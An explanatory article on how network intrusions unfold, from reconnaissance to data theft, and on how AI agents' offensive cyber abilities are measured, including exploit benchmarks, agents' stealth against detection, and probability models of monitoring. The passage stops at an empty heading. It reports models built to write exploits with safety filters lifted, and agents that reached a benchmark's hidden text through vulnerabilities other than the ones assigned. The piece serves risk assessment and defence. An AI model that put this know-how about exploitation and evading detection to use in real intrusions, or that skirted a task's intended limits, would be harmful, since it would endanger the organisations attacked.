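# End-to-end cyber intrusions by AI: how they differ from single exploits, and how they are measured

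## What happens in a network intrusion from start to finish?

In a network intrusion, someone enters an organisation's computers without permission and uses that access to steal information, take control of systems or do damage. In an end-to-end intrusion, the attacker completes every stage, from studying the target to reaching the final goal. The steps form an attack chain, in which later steps depend on what the attacker gained in earlier ones. People have run such operations by hand for at least two decades. Researchers, AI companies and governments now test whether AI models can run them too, and those tests are hard to judge without knowing how people carry out intrusions.

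Intrusions usually take days or longer. According to *M-Trends 2026* (2026), an annual report from Google's incident-response business, Mandiant, attackers spent a median of 14 days inside the networks Mandiant investigated in 2025 before anyone noticed, up from 11 a year earlier. Long espionage operations account for much of the rise. The figure covers only intrusions that somebody eventually discovered.

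### Getting in

An attacker usually starts with reconnaissance, the study of the target. The attacker collects the names and email addresses of staff, the organisation's business relationships and details of the software it exposes to the internet, then uses these to choose a way in. Reconnaissance leaves few traces because much of it takes place on public websites that the victim does not run, but evidence sometimes turns up later. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011) describes three intrusion attempts that the defence contractor Lockheed Martin dealt with in March 2009. In two of them, a malicious email attachment displayed a harmless document identical to one on a professional association's website, from which the company's analysts worked out that the attackers had been reading that site.

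The attacker also prepares rented servers, email accounts, website addresses and malicious software before acting. The victim can't see most of this preparation either.

Initial access is the attacker's entry into the network. Attackers can get in through a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or its configuration. To do so they need an exploit, a working method of using that particular vulnerability. They can also get in without a software flaw, for example when an employee opens a malicious file or gives away a password. Among the 2025 cases where Mandiant could establish how the attacker got in, exploits accounted for 32%. Voice phishing, in which a caller talks someone into granting access, accounted for 11%, and stolen credentials for 9%. Email phishing accounted for 6%, down from 22% in 2022. The traces depend on the route and may include a suspicious message in a mailbox, an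 abnormal request in a web server's records, or an otherwise ordinary sign-in at an unusual time or from an unusual place.

The attacker's initial access may not last. A password stops working when its owner changes it, and a malicious program may vanish when the machine restarts. The attacker therefore tries to establish a foothold, the first lasting access to a machine inside the target network. The attacker often does this by installing a backdoor, a hidden program that allows them to return. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, uses the term "persistence" for the methods that keep access through restarts and changed passwords. These methods tend to leave evidence on the machine, such as an unfamiliar file, an altered start-up setting or a new account. Once the foothold is in place, the attacker still needs a way to control the machine from outside the network.

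### Command and control

Command and control is the channel through which an attacker directs compromised machines and receives data from them. Usually, the backdoor sends a short message, called a beacon, at intervals to an internet server that the attacker controls, and the server replies with instructions. The infected machine makes the first contact because company firewalls generally block incoming connections from strangers but let employees' computers connect to the internet.

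The attacker needs this channel because the later stages require decisions that can't be made in advance. An intruder who has just reached an unfamiliar network does not know which machines hold the valuable files or whose password opens them. Self-spreading malware can follow fixed rules, but Hutchins and colleagues describe backdoors in targeted espionage that required manual work, with the channel giving intruders "hands on the keyboard" access. The attacker uses the channel to send instructions and additional tools and to receive results, often including stolen files.

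Losing the channel can therefore end an operation even while the malicious software remains in place. The backdoors still run, but no one can send them commands, and whatever they have gathered stays where it is. The attacker has to break in again or find another way to reach the machines. Experienced attackers prepare for this with precautions catalogued by MITRE, an American non-profit. These include fallback channels for when the main one fails and software that can check thousands of possible addresses for commands, which makes the channel hard to block or take over. An attacker who also has a working password for the company's remote-access service may not need the backdoor at all.

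Defenders look for command and control because it recurs. An exploit may take effect once, in a fraction of a second, but the control channel has to cross the network's boundary repeatedly for as long as the attacker wants to work. Attackers also tend to reuse it. In the third of the 2009 attempts on Lockheed Martin, the attackers changed the sender and the lure and exploited a flaw unknown to both the software's maker and the defenders, but they used the same backdoor and control server as before.

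An attacker's command channel is harder to find when it resembles normal business traffic. MITRE lists attackers who hide instructions in ordinary web traffic, encrypt them, or send them through cloud services that the victim's machines already use. Others use legitimate remote-support software. Defenders must then rely on indirect signs, such as connections at unusually regular intervals or one computer repeatedly contacting an address that no other machine in the organization visits.

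### From one machine to the goal

The first machine an intruder reaches is seldom the target, and the first account often belongs to an ordinary employee. Privilege escalation means gaining more rights on a system than the attacker started with. CISA notes that attackers can often enter and explore a network without special rights but need them to achieve their goals. Administrator rights may let an intruder read other users' files, turn off security software and get to where a computer stores passwords. Traces of escalation include an account that suddenly has new rights, a system program that behaves abnormally and security software that has stopped reporting.

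Credential access, the theft of account names and passwords, often follows. A program that reads the computer's password store can set off an alarm, but a later sign-in with the stolen passwords is harder to detect because the credentials are valid. Dark Reading's *How Lockheed Martin's 'Kill Chain' Stopped SecurID Attack* (2013) describes how Lockheed Martin found an intruder with legitimate credentials in its network in mid-2011. The staff had at first taken the intruder for a new colleague. "We almost missed it," said Steve Adegbite, the company's director of cybersecurity.

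The attacker uses those accounts for lateral movement, which means moving from one compromised machine to others in the same network. Google Cloud's *Targeted attack life cycle* describes attackers who first learn where the organisation keeps information and which people hold key roles, then use the captured accounts to enter more systems. Each new machine may contain more passwords and give the attacker a better view of the network. Defenders may see one account signing in to many computers in a short time, or connections between machines that do not normally communicate.

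Much of this activity is hard to tell from maintenance because intruders use the same administrative tools as the IT department. A technician checking a network connection and an intruder learning the layout may run the same standard program. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) warns against raising an alarm every time such tools are used. Knowing who ran the program, on which machine, and what happened before and after helps an analyst tell the two apart.

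Once attackers find the right systems, they collect documents, emails, database records or screenshots. Collection leaves signs such as one account opening thousands of files, or large archives in odd places. The attackers then send the material out of the network. They often compress and encrypt it first, and may send it in small portions to avoid notice. At that point, the defender's best remaining evidence is the volume and destination of the outgoing traffic.

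Some attackers want to cause disruption instead, and may destroy data, alter it, or encrypt it and demand a ransom. Mandiant reports that ransomware groups now target backups, identity services and the systems that manage virtual machines, so that victims cannot recover without paying. Victims do notice ransomware, though usually too late. Tampering can be harder to notice, since CISA points out that business processes can look fine after an attacker has altered them.

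### The kill chain and ATT&CK

The best-known description of an intrusion as a fixed sequence comes from a 2011 paper by Hutchins and colleagues at Lockheed Martin. They borrowed the term "kill chain" from US military doctrine, which breaks the targeting of an enemy into steps that must all succeed. Their intrusion kill chain has seven phases: reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. In weaponization, the attacker packages an exploit with a backdoor, and in delivery, sends the package to the target. Hutchins and colleagues intended the sequence to guide defenders, since blocking any one phase should stop the attack.

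The first six of the seven phases give the attacker working control of a first machine. The seventh covers privilege escalation, lateral movement, collection and theft. This division suited a company trying to stop malicious emails before they did harm, but it gives little detail about what happens inside the network.

MITRE's ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour, covers that part in far more detail. MITRE began it in 2013 to help defenders detect intruders who had already got in, and published it in May 2015. The catalogue is organised by tactics, which are the attacker's short-term goals, such as stealing credentials. Each tactic has a list of techniques, which are ways of reaching that goal. The 2015 edition had 9 tactics and 96 techniques. By October 2026, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the part covering business networks had 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 more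 specific sub-techniques.

MITRE has revised its tactics as its understanding of attacks has changed. Strom and colleagues explain that collection was once part of exfiltration, the removal of data. MITRE separated them because attackers may gather data well before they remove it, and defenders can catch the two activities in different places. It added a tactic for disruption and destruction in 2019, after a rise in ransomware and data-wiping attacks. In April 2026, it split "defense evasion" into stealth (hiding) and defense impairment (breaking security tools) (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026).

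The table roughly matches the stages above to the kill chain and MITRE's list of tactics. It has no row for stealth or defense impairment because attackers may pursue them at any point.

| Stage | Kill chain phase | ATT&CK tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance and preparation | Reconnaissance, weaponization | Reconnaissance, resource development |
| Initial access | Delivery, exploitation | Initial access, execution |
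| Foothold | Installation | Persistence |
| Command and control | Command and control | Command and control |
| Privilege escalation | Actions on objectives | Privilege escalation |
| Credential access | Actions on objectives | Credential access |
| Lateral movement | Actions on objectives | Discovery, lateral movement |
| Collection | Actions on objectives | Collection |
| Theft or disruption | Actions on objectives | Exfiltration, impact |

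The more important difference is that in the kill chain, each phase has to succeed before the next can begin. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes ATT&CK's tactics as unordered and adds that a single intrusion may not include all of them, because an attacker's goals change along the way. The kill chain is therefore useful for seeing which steps depend on others, while ATT&CK is more useful for recording what a particular intruder did, including steps that were repeated or happened in an unexpected order.

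Critics of the kill chain object that real intrusions repeat some stages and skip others. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) calls it an idealised description that attackers do not always follow. Trend Micro's *Understanding Targeted Attacks* says that attackers constantly repeat lateral movement and gather new intelligence as they go. A Black Hat conference paper that sets out Mandiant's version of the attack lifecycle says that not all targeted attacks follow its exact flow. The security researcher Paul Pols proposed a longer "unified kill chain" of 18 stages in 2017, and *Multi-Stage Attack Detection via Kill Chain State Machines* (2021) notes that an attack may omit some of those stages and repeat others.

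Mandiant's case figures suggest that such shortcuts are common. In 10% of the 2025 cases with a known entry route, the attacker came in through a foothold that a different group had already made, and so could skip most of the early work. Mandiant has seen one group hand access to another in under 30 seconds. An intruder with a stolen password can also sign in without using an exploit. Intrusions therefore don't all follow the same route, but the later steps still depend on having a foothold, whether the attacker builds it or buys it.

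### Operation Night Dragon

Operation Night Dragon, a series of intrusions into oil, energy and petrochemical companies, is a well-documented example of how people work through these stages. The main account is *Global Energy Cyberattacks* (2011) by McAfee, a security company that investigated the intrusions. McAfee dates the start of the coordinated attacks to November 2009, but says elsewhere in the report that the effort had gone on for at least two years and perhaps four.

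The attackers got in by exploiting flaws in the companies' public-facing web servers, sending deceptive emails to employees with laptops, and taking over accounts that staff used to connect from outside. On the compromised web servers they placed widely available hacking tools, which gave them a foothold from which to reach the internal network. There they captured passwords, first for the administrators of individual machines and then for the accounts that governed the whole network. They used each set of passwords to reach more sensitive computers and look for more passwords, repeating these steps rather than going through them once in order.

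The attackers first used the victims' own web servers as relays for command and control. Later they found they could make infected machines communicate directly with the internet. They installed a remote-control program on dozens of machines in each company, which let them view a victim's screen, browse the files and run programs. Some of the control servers ran on rented space in the United States and others on compromised machines in the Netherlands.

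The remote-control program had the control server's address written into each copy, and the server could not change a copy once it was in place. If the address changed, the attackers lost contact with the program and had to get back into every affected machine by some other means to replace it. The program did not spread by itself, so someone had to put it on each computer. Infected machines also sent a beacon about every five seconds, with a recognisable marker in each message, so defenders who knew the pattern could find them easily.

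The intruders were after commercial secrets. They took email archives, including those of executives, and documents on oil and gas field operations, exploration financing and bids. Sometimes they copied files to the companies' own web servers and downloaded them from there. They also collected data from industrial control systems at some companies, but McAfee does not report any damage.

McAfee calls the methods "relatively unsophisticated" and says this is a large part of why they worked. Most of what the intruders did looked like routine administration under valid administrator accounts. They sometimes also disabled antivirus software. They left evidence in sign-in records, altered system settings and network traffic, but investigators only later connected it to a single campaign.

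People directed the operation throughout, apparently during office hours. McAfee found that the data theft took place on weekdays between nine and five, Beijing time, from internet addresses in Beijing. It took this as a sign that the attackers were salaried employees rather than freelance hackers. McAfee is less certain about who they were than its report's summary suggests. It cites strong evidence that they were based in China, but also says that it has only circumstantial evidence and cannot name those responsible. The sequence of the intrusion is more certain, because investigators could reconstruct it from the machines.

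### AI agents, harnesses and token budgets

In Night Dragon, a person read what came back from each compromised machine and decided what to try next. An AI agent, which is a model that uses software tools over many steps to pursue a goal, can take over that role. A model by itself only produces text, so developers add a harness, which is software that gives the model tools and memory and runs it in a loop. The model proposes an action, the harness carries it out on a computer and returns the result as text, and the model then chooses another action. How far an agent gets depends on both the model and the harness, so the same model can get different results with a different harness.

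Like a human attacker, an agent that runs outside the target network needs command and control to reach the machines inside and learn what happened there.

Models handle text in tokens, small units that are often a word or part of one. A token budget limits how much text a model may read and write in one attempt, and it roughly measures the computation used. Long intrusions use many tokens because every file listing, error message and failed sign-in adds text for the model to read. An agent with a small budget may therefore run out before it reaches the goal, even if it could have completed each of the remaining steps.

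## How does a whole intrusion differ from a single exploit?

An exploit uses a single vulnerability to gain something specific, such as the ability to run programs on a particular server. In a whole intrusion, the attacker then has to work out what that server can reach, which accounts are worth stealing and how to get from there to the goal. Many tests of AI models cover only the exploit, because a single vulnerability is easier to set up and the result is easier to score. A high score on such a test means a model has one of the skills an attacker may need for an intrusion.

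### What a single exploit takes

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) measured this skill on 898 vulnerabilities from real software. Of these, 520 were in ordinary programs, 185 in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, and 193 in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. Academic researchers designed the test, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave feedback and helped with some of the experiments.

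For each vulnerability, the agent received the program's source code, a working copy of the program, a description of the vulnerability and an input that triggers it. It did not receive the fix, which would have revealed the cause. The agent had two hours to turn the trigger into an exploit that runs code it has no right to run. Each target held a hidden piece of text that the agent could read only by running such code. An AI judge read the record of each successful attempt to check that the agent had used the intended vulnerability and not an easier one.

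In one successful attempt, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 started from five lines of code that crashed a debugging version of the browser component but produced only a harmless error in the normal version. It worked out the cause of the crash and found a variation that made the normal version read memory it should not. It extended this until it could read any part of the program's memory, then used what it had learned to control what the program ran next. Partway through, it tried to read the hidden text directly, failed, and found another way. When the researchers switched the usual protections back on, GPT-5.4 could no longer complete the exploit.

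Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of the 898 vulnerabilities (17%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120 (13%). GPT-5.4 succeeded on 54, and the other four models on at most 15 each. These figures come from runs without the standard protections that real software has. When Wang and colleagues repeated the successful attempts with protections on, Mythos Preview succeeded on 45 of its 157 and GPT-5.5 on 21 of its 120. Anthropic and OpenAI had also lifted the filters that normally block such requests. With OpenAI's default filters in place, GPT-5.5 made no progress on any exploit.

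Newer models do much better. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber, a security model that OpenAI released to approved customers in November 2026, scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, against 32.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber. These scores are not directly comparable with the 13% and 17% from May, because the test set-up makes a large difference. VPN Central's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.5-Cyber to Help Defenders Find and Patch Vulnerabilities Faster* gives OpenAI's own score for GPT-5.5 as 25.95%, about twice what Wang and colleagues found for the same model. It also gives 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, which is higher than the 32.1% for the later GPT-5.6 Cyber, even though OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Cyber beats GPT-5.5 Cyber on ExploitGym. OpenAI had probably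 moved to a new in-house version of the test by then.

Even so, ExploitGym separates strong models from weaker ones. The research group Epoch AI notes in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both scored near the maximum on many of the benchmarks first used to compare them, which hid a large gap in exploit-writing ability.

Exploits have also become fairly cheap. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a single automated run that confirmed and patched 948 vulnerabilities in Linux for $1.2 million, or about $1,270 each. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) reports that GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, built working exploits for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each, using security fixes that the developers had published but not yet shipped to users.

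All 948 of the Linux vulnerabilities allow privilege escalation, which gives more rights to an attacker who can already run programs on the machine. An attacker who could exploit every one of them would still need a way into the machine and have to decide what to do with the extra rights.

### What a chain adds

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) makes the same distinction in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Its capture-the-flag tasks are self-contained puzzles solved by retrieving a hidden piece of text, and even the expert-level ones test specific skills in isolation. Real attacks link dozens of steps across many machines and take skilled people hours, days or weeks.

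Much of the added difficulty comes from incomplete information. An agent in ExploitGym has the source code and an exact copy of its target. An intruder in an unfamiliar network knows only what it can learn from the machines it controls. It may know that a server exists but not whether it holds payroll records or nothing of value, or whether anyone would notice a connection to it. The intruder has to act on guesses and revise them as results come back.

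An intruder also has to remember what it has gained. A password found in the first hour may open a machine that the intruder discovers only on the third day. The intruder needs a record of which accounts it holds, where each one works, which machines it controls and what it has already tried. A person can keep this record in notes, but an AI agent can take only a limited amount of text into account at once. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, describes in *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* how important details could drop out as that space filled up in the models of late 2025. Harnesses can help by saving notes outside the model, but the agent must still know what to write down and when to look it up.

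An agent carrying out a whole intrusion also has to choose a route. The designers of an exploit test have already picked the target, but a network contains many machines and accounts, most of which don't help the agent reach its goal. An agent can carry out each action correctly and still spend its time on the wrong ones. Irregular found that the models it tested were good at proposing the next command for a given service, but poor at working out which possibility to test next or what to try when a path was blocked.

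The steps also require very different skills, such as persuading an employee to open a file, corrupting a program's memory, and finding the right documents among millions. A model's ability can be uneven even within exploit-writing. Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 overall in ExploitGym, but GPT-5.5 exploited 22 kernel vulnerabilities to Mythos Preview's 12. Across the benchmark, Mythos Preview exploited 56 vulnerabilities that GPT-5.5 did not, and GPT-5.5 exploited 26 that Mythos Preview did not. In a chain of steps, one weak skill can stop the whole operation if there is no way around the step that needs it.

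Failures are also harder to undo in an intrusion. An ExploitGym agent can reset its target to a clean state at any time. An intruder who crashes a live server can't restart it discreetly, and an account that locks after too many wrong passwords stays locked. The intruder must also decide when to abandon an approach, and it is hard to avoid stopping too early or too late. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early because they concluded that a vulnerability could not be exploited. Stopping early is a mistake when the vulnerability is the whole task, but it may be sensible in a network with other ways forward.

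Finally, the intruder has to avoid detection, possibly for weeks. ExploitGym does not penalize an agent for noise, and AISI says the simulated networks it used for Mythos Preview did not penalize actions that would set off security alerts. In a defended network, the fastest way to learn the layout may also be the easiest to notice. Avoiding detection makes all the other problems harder, because it limits how much an intruder can explore, how many guesses it can check and how often it can retry.

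### The arithmetic of a long chain

A simple probability model illustrates how these difficulties combine. Suppose an intrusion has *n* steps, all necessary, and each succeeds with probability *p* regardless of how the others went. The chain then succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. With *n* = 32, the number of steps in one of AISI's simulated company networks, the chain succeeds about 19% of the time if *p* = 0.95 and 72% of the time if *p* = 0.99.

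An improvement of four percentage points on each step would look minor on a test of single steps, but it makes the whole chain almost four times as likely to succeed. This is one reason the ability to complete long intrusions can seem to arrive suddenly.

Retries matter even more. An agent that succeeds on only 80% of its tries would complete the 32-step chain less than once in a thousand attempts (0.8³² ≈ 0.0008). If it gets three tries at each step, it fails a step only when all three fail, which happens 0.8% of the time (0.2³ = 0.008). It then succeeds at each step 99.2% of the time and completes the chain about 77% of the time (0.992³² ≈ 0.77).

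Every try also risks detection. An agent with an 80% success rate per try and up to three tries per step makes 1.24 tries per step on average, or about 40 over 32 steps. If each try takes five actions, the intrusion takes about 200 actions. If each action carries a 1% chance of detection, the probability of completing all 200 unseen is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13.

The table combines the two effects for 32 steps with five actions per try. The number of actions per try and the detection rates are illustrative assumptions.

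| Success per try | Tries allowed per step | Chance of detection per action | Chance of finishing unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | None | 0.08% |
| 80% | 3 | None | 77% |
| 80% | 1 | 1% | 0.02% |
| 80% | 3 | 1% | 11% |
| 80% | 3 | 0.1% | 64% |
| 100% | 1 | 1% | 20% |

Retries still help when defenders are watching, raising the chance of success from 0.02% to 11%. But they help far less than in an unwatched network, and unlimited retries would raise the figure only to 14%. In the last two rows, an agent that never fails a step still finishes unnoticed only 20% of the time, because the chain takes 160 actions. The 80% agent does much better than that if each of its actions is ten times less likely to draw attention, so at these rates an intruder gains more from avoiding detection than from failing fewer steps.

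Monitoring lowers success rates most for weak agents. An agent whose attempts succeed half the time will always reach the end of an unmonitored network if it has unlimited attempts. If each action has a 1% chance of being detected, it reaches the end undetected about 4% of the time. A test without defenders can therefore overstate the ability of an agent that relies on trying everything.

### Where the arithmetic breaks down

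The steps of a real intrusion are not independent of each other, although the model assumes they are. Some networks are badly run throughout, so an intruder who finds the first step easy will probably find the rest easy. If each step succeeds 99% of the time in half of all networks and 91% of the time in the other half, the average is still 95%. But the whole chain now succeeds in 39% of cases rather than 19%, and nearly all of those successes are in the poorly defended half. An average success rate per step can therefore understate the danger to weak networks and overstate the danger to strong ones.

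Retries help an attacker less when their outcomes depend on each other. The rise from 0.0008 to 0.77 assumes that each new try has an independent 80% chance of success. If the first try failed because the administrators had already fixed the vulnerability, the second and third will fail too. ExploitGym tested the value of persistence by giving two models six hours per vulnerability instead of two. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 15 successes within the first half hour and then made almost no further progress, while Mythos Preview was still adding successes well after two hours. More time is not quite the same as more tries, but the comparison suggests that persistence helps an agent only if it can find something different to try.

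Routes also branch, whereas the formula treats a chain as a single line. If an intruder has two ways of doing every step, each with a 95% chance of working, then a step fails only when both do, and the chain succeeds 92% of the time instead of 19%. Having two complete but separate routes helps much less, giving a 35% chance that at least one works. Being able to switch partway without losing progress matters most.

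Capable agents look for alternatives to the vulnerability they are given. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 retrieved the hidden text from another 90 targets by using a different vulnerability, and Mythos Preview did so from another 69. Usually the agent had come across a more useful vulnerability near the assigned one. Occasionally it decided that the assigned one was hopeless and searched for another. Wang and colleagues did not count these as successes because they wanted to compare agents on the same vulnerabilities, but a real attacker would not care about the difference. The same thing happens at the scale of a network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network where the models found attack paths even though the designers had not deliberately planted any.

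The number of steps in an intrusion isn't fixed, because one strong exploit can skip several stages. If it gives an outsider full control of a system that manages other machines, the intruder may need no separate privilege escalation and little lateral movement. If each step has a 95% chance of success, cutting the chain from 32 steps to 20 raises the chance of completing it from 19% to 36%. Buying access from another group also shortens the chain.

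Even for a single route, the number of steps depends on how the work is divided. Splitting each of 32 steps in two gives 64 easier steps but leaves the intrusion unchanged. "Writing an exploit" might count as one step, yet Mythos Preview averaged about 226 model calls for each vulnerability it successfully exploited. A per-step figure from one test therefore can't be applied to another test in which the work is divided differently.

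The risk of detection also isn't the same for every action. Signing in once with a stolen password may look normal, but signing in to fifty machines in ten minutes does not. An alert doesn't necessarily end an intrusion either, because somebody has to read it, believe it and act before the attacker finishes. The 1% in the calculation would therefore have to be the chance that an action triggers a response in time. Nobody has a good general estimate of that number, and it must vary enormously between organisations.

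The arithmetic is therefore a poor way to predict whether a particular attack will succeed. It is more useful for identifying which abilities matter, and these include recovery, choice of route and stealth as well as the ability to complete each step.

### Is a chain just many exploits in a row?

One could still argue that intrusions need no separate ability, because a model that can exploit almost anything would get through a network by exploiting one machine after another. Tests like ExploitGym would then be enough.

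A model that gets better at building hard exploits will probably get better at intrusions, and vice versa, because the two require some of the same habits. Building a hard exploit is itself a long task in which the agent forms a theory, tests it, keeps track of what it has learned and starts again when it is wrong. GPT-5.4 worked this way on the browser vulnerability. Mythos Preview, which had the most successes in the original ExploitGym tests, was also the first model to complete AISI's 32-step network. A strong exploit can also skip stages of an intrusion, so skill at exploits can make up for some weakness elsewhere.

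Many steps in real intrusions involve no exploit. In most of the 2025 cases where Mandiant knew the entry route, the attacker got in without one. Once inside, intruders can often use valid accounts, as the Night Dragon intruders did. They had to recognise which passwords mattered, find the machines those passwords opened, and behave enough like administrators to avoid suspicion. ExploitGym can't measure these skills because it counts only unauthorised code execution through a given vulnerability.

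The two abilities have also not always gone together in practice. Night Dragon succeeded with fairly simple methods. In late 2025, models solved roughly 60% of Irregular's hardest self-contained tasks, which included chaining several vulnerabilities together, up from almost none in the middle of that year. But Irregular found that long attack chains were still an effective barrier, and that the models relied on people to set goals, coordinate the work and correct mistakes.

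That barrier has since weakened considerably, at least in tests. GPT-6 Astra solved AISI's Zero Energy network without human help in every run it completed. But in 2025, models could already write difficult exploits while still struggling to navigate networks, so a good exploit score would have been a misleading guide to what they could do on their own.

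## Why does it matter whether a human has to run the intrusion?

Far more organisations are open to attack than criminals and spies break into. One explanation is that too few people have the skills to carry out intrusions. If so, an AI agent that could carry out an entire intrusion would remove a limit that has protected many badly defended organisations, and intrusions could multiply even if attackers invented no new techniques.

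Murphy and Stone (2025) make this argument at length in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*. They see no shortage of targets. In a UK government survey they cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40% had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Trained attackers are much scarcer, partly because the same skills earn good salaries in legitimate software jobs and partly because the risk of arrest deters some people who have them. The ransomware group Conti listed job openings that required considerable training, which suggests it would have carried out more attacks if it had had more staff.

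This evidence is indirect, since nobody has measured how much attacks would increase with more attackers. Murphy and Stone also discuss a rival explanation, that attackers hold back to avoid provoking governments, in which case cheaper labour would change less. They reply that restraint becomes harder to coordinate as the number of attackers grows, and that attackers can't reliably predict the damage they will do. The group allegedly behind the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel pipeline company, said afterwards that it had not meant to cause widespread shortages.

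Human labour limits intrusions in several ways, and automation would not loosen them all equally.

### Cost per target

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* separates attacks that cost about the same however many people they reach, such as a mass email, from attacks that take effort for each victim. Attackers who must put effort into each victim reach far fewer people, so they need victims worth much more than average. In an example from *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than it earned.

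A network intrusion takes effort for each victim because someone has to learn the victim's network. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr et al., 2025) defines an attack's value as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a vulnerability and building an exploit. Attackers have had to choose between using one crude method on everyone and attacking a few rich targets in depth.

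Murphy and Stone report that WannaCry, a self-spreading ransomware program, hit hundreds of thousands of computers in 2017 and caused over $4 billion in losses, but that victims paid only about $250,000. The motive is still unclear and may not have been profit. WannaCry needed no human effort for each victim, but it could not adapt to them. A language model could read a victim's files and work out what they would pay most to protect. When Carlini and colleagues searched half a million emails from the energy company Enron, a model found over 600 passwords, and more than 95% of its finds were correct. A conventional tool found about half as many, with just under 70% correct. Searching the whole collection cost $60 to $100 with the cheapest suitable models and $1.50 with the conventional tool.

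A rough calculation shows how labour costs protect small organisations. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) gives the average pay of an American penetration tester, someone who breaks into systems with the owner's permission, as $125,034 a year, or about $60 an hour. If an intrusion takes 100 hours at that rate and one attempt in ten succeeds, each success must bring in $60,000 for the attacker to break even. The cheaper of two agents in the same paper cost $18.21 an hour and would lower that figure to about $18,000 if it needed the same hours and succeeded as often. The other cost $59 an hour and would have saved almost nothing. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025), which describes a research prototype that cost about $0.70 a run, argues that victims once too small to be worth attacking could become profitable.

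### Many targets at once

A criminal group with enough computing power can start a thousand copies of an agent by tomorrow, but even a rich group can't hire a thousand skilled intruders that fast. This matters most when many targets become vulnerable at once. Murphy and Stone's examples are a flaw in a widely used product and a large batch of stolen passwords posted online. A human team would get through only some of the targets before the others installed the fix or changed their passwords. ARTEMIS, the harness in the penetration-testing comparison, already used agents in parallel. When a scan turned up something interesting, it started another agent to investigate in the background, and it sometimes investigated several targets at once.

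Launching many attacks helps an attacker less against a single well-defended target. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) considers a network with *n* defences, each of which fails against a given attack with probability *p*. One attack gets past all of them with probability *p*ⁿ, and at least one of *N* independent attacks does so with probability 1 − (1 − *p*ⁿ)ᴺ. With ten defences that each fail 43% of the time, five attacks have about a 0.1% chance of producing a breach. If the number of attacks rises to five million, the defender needs only 17 more defences of the same quality to keep the risk that low.

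The formula assumes that defences fail independently, but one stolen administrator password may defeat several at once. Many of the organisations Murphy and Stone worry about also lack ten working defences, let alone 27. An attacker who will accept any victim has no reason to attack one network five million times. An attacker who tries 10,000 weak organisations once each and succeeds 1% of the time gets 100 victims. Scale is therefore a greater danger to the many weak organisations than to the few strong ones.

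### Speed against the defender's response

Human intruders take time to read results and decide what to do next, which gives defenders a chance to catch them. The median intrusion in Mandiant's data goes undiscovered for 14 days, which would be too late to stop an intruder who finished in an afternoon. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI risks to critical infrastructure, notes that AI shortens the attacker's work while defenders still have to wait for approvals and human checks.

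Lohn also models defences that only delay an intruder. The chance of getting through *n* of them undetected is e^(−λτ*n*), where λ is the rate at which defenders detect intruders and τ is the time needed to overcome one defence. If λτ is 1 and there are ten defences, the intruder succeeds about 0.005% of the time. An intruder who works twice as fast succeeds about 0.7% of the time, nearly 150 times as often. Doubling the number of attacks instead would only double the risk. If defenders also detect intruders twice as fast, each attack's chance of success returns to about 0.005%.

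AI can't speed up every part of an intrusion. Lohn points out that network scans are already automatic, that phishing has to wait for a person to respond, and that files travel no faster than the network allows. Defenders can also deliberately slow an intrusion by limiting transfers or requiring a person to approve risky actions, and intruders often go slowly to avoid alerts. AI should therefore save the most time between steps, when a human intruder would be reading and thinking.

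Speed also matters to governments because sophisticated operations take months of planning and thousands of hours of labour, according to *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025). States must therefore prepare access long before they know whether they will need it, and much of that work is wasted. Withers thinks this helps explain why cyberattacks played only a modest part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Faster operations would be more useful in war and would leave less time for diplomacy.

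### Persistence

The Night Dragon intruders seem to have worked office hours. An AI agent can work 168 hours a week instead of 40 and keep returning to the same target for as long as someone pays to run it.

Persistence also gives defenders more chances to notice an intruder. In another of Lohn's models, attackers learn from failure, and a defence they have broken stays broken until the defender detects them and repairs it. Suppose there are 15 defences, each takes 20 tries on average to break, and each try has a 5% chance of detection. Even with 100,000 separate attackers, the chance that any of them gets through is under 5%. Doubling the detection rate reduces that chance to about one in a hundred million. The result depends on defenders finding and repairing everything the intruder broke, which would be hard for an understaffed company.

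An agent that makes its own decisions may also need less contact with its operator. Withers notes that doing without this contact, known as command and control, has been very expensive. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged an Iranian nuclear facility, worked with little outside contact, but its makers needed years of intelligence gathering and custom engineering to program its actions in advance. A sufficiently adaptable agent could work out more of those actions during the intrusion, but it would still need a control channel if its model ran outside the target's network.

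### The skill an operator needs

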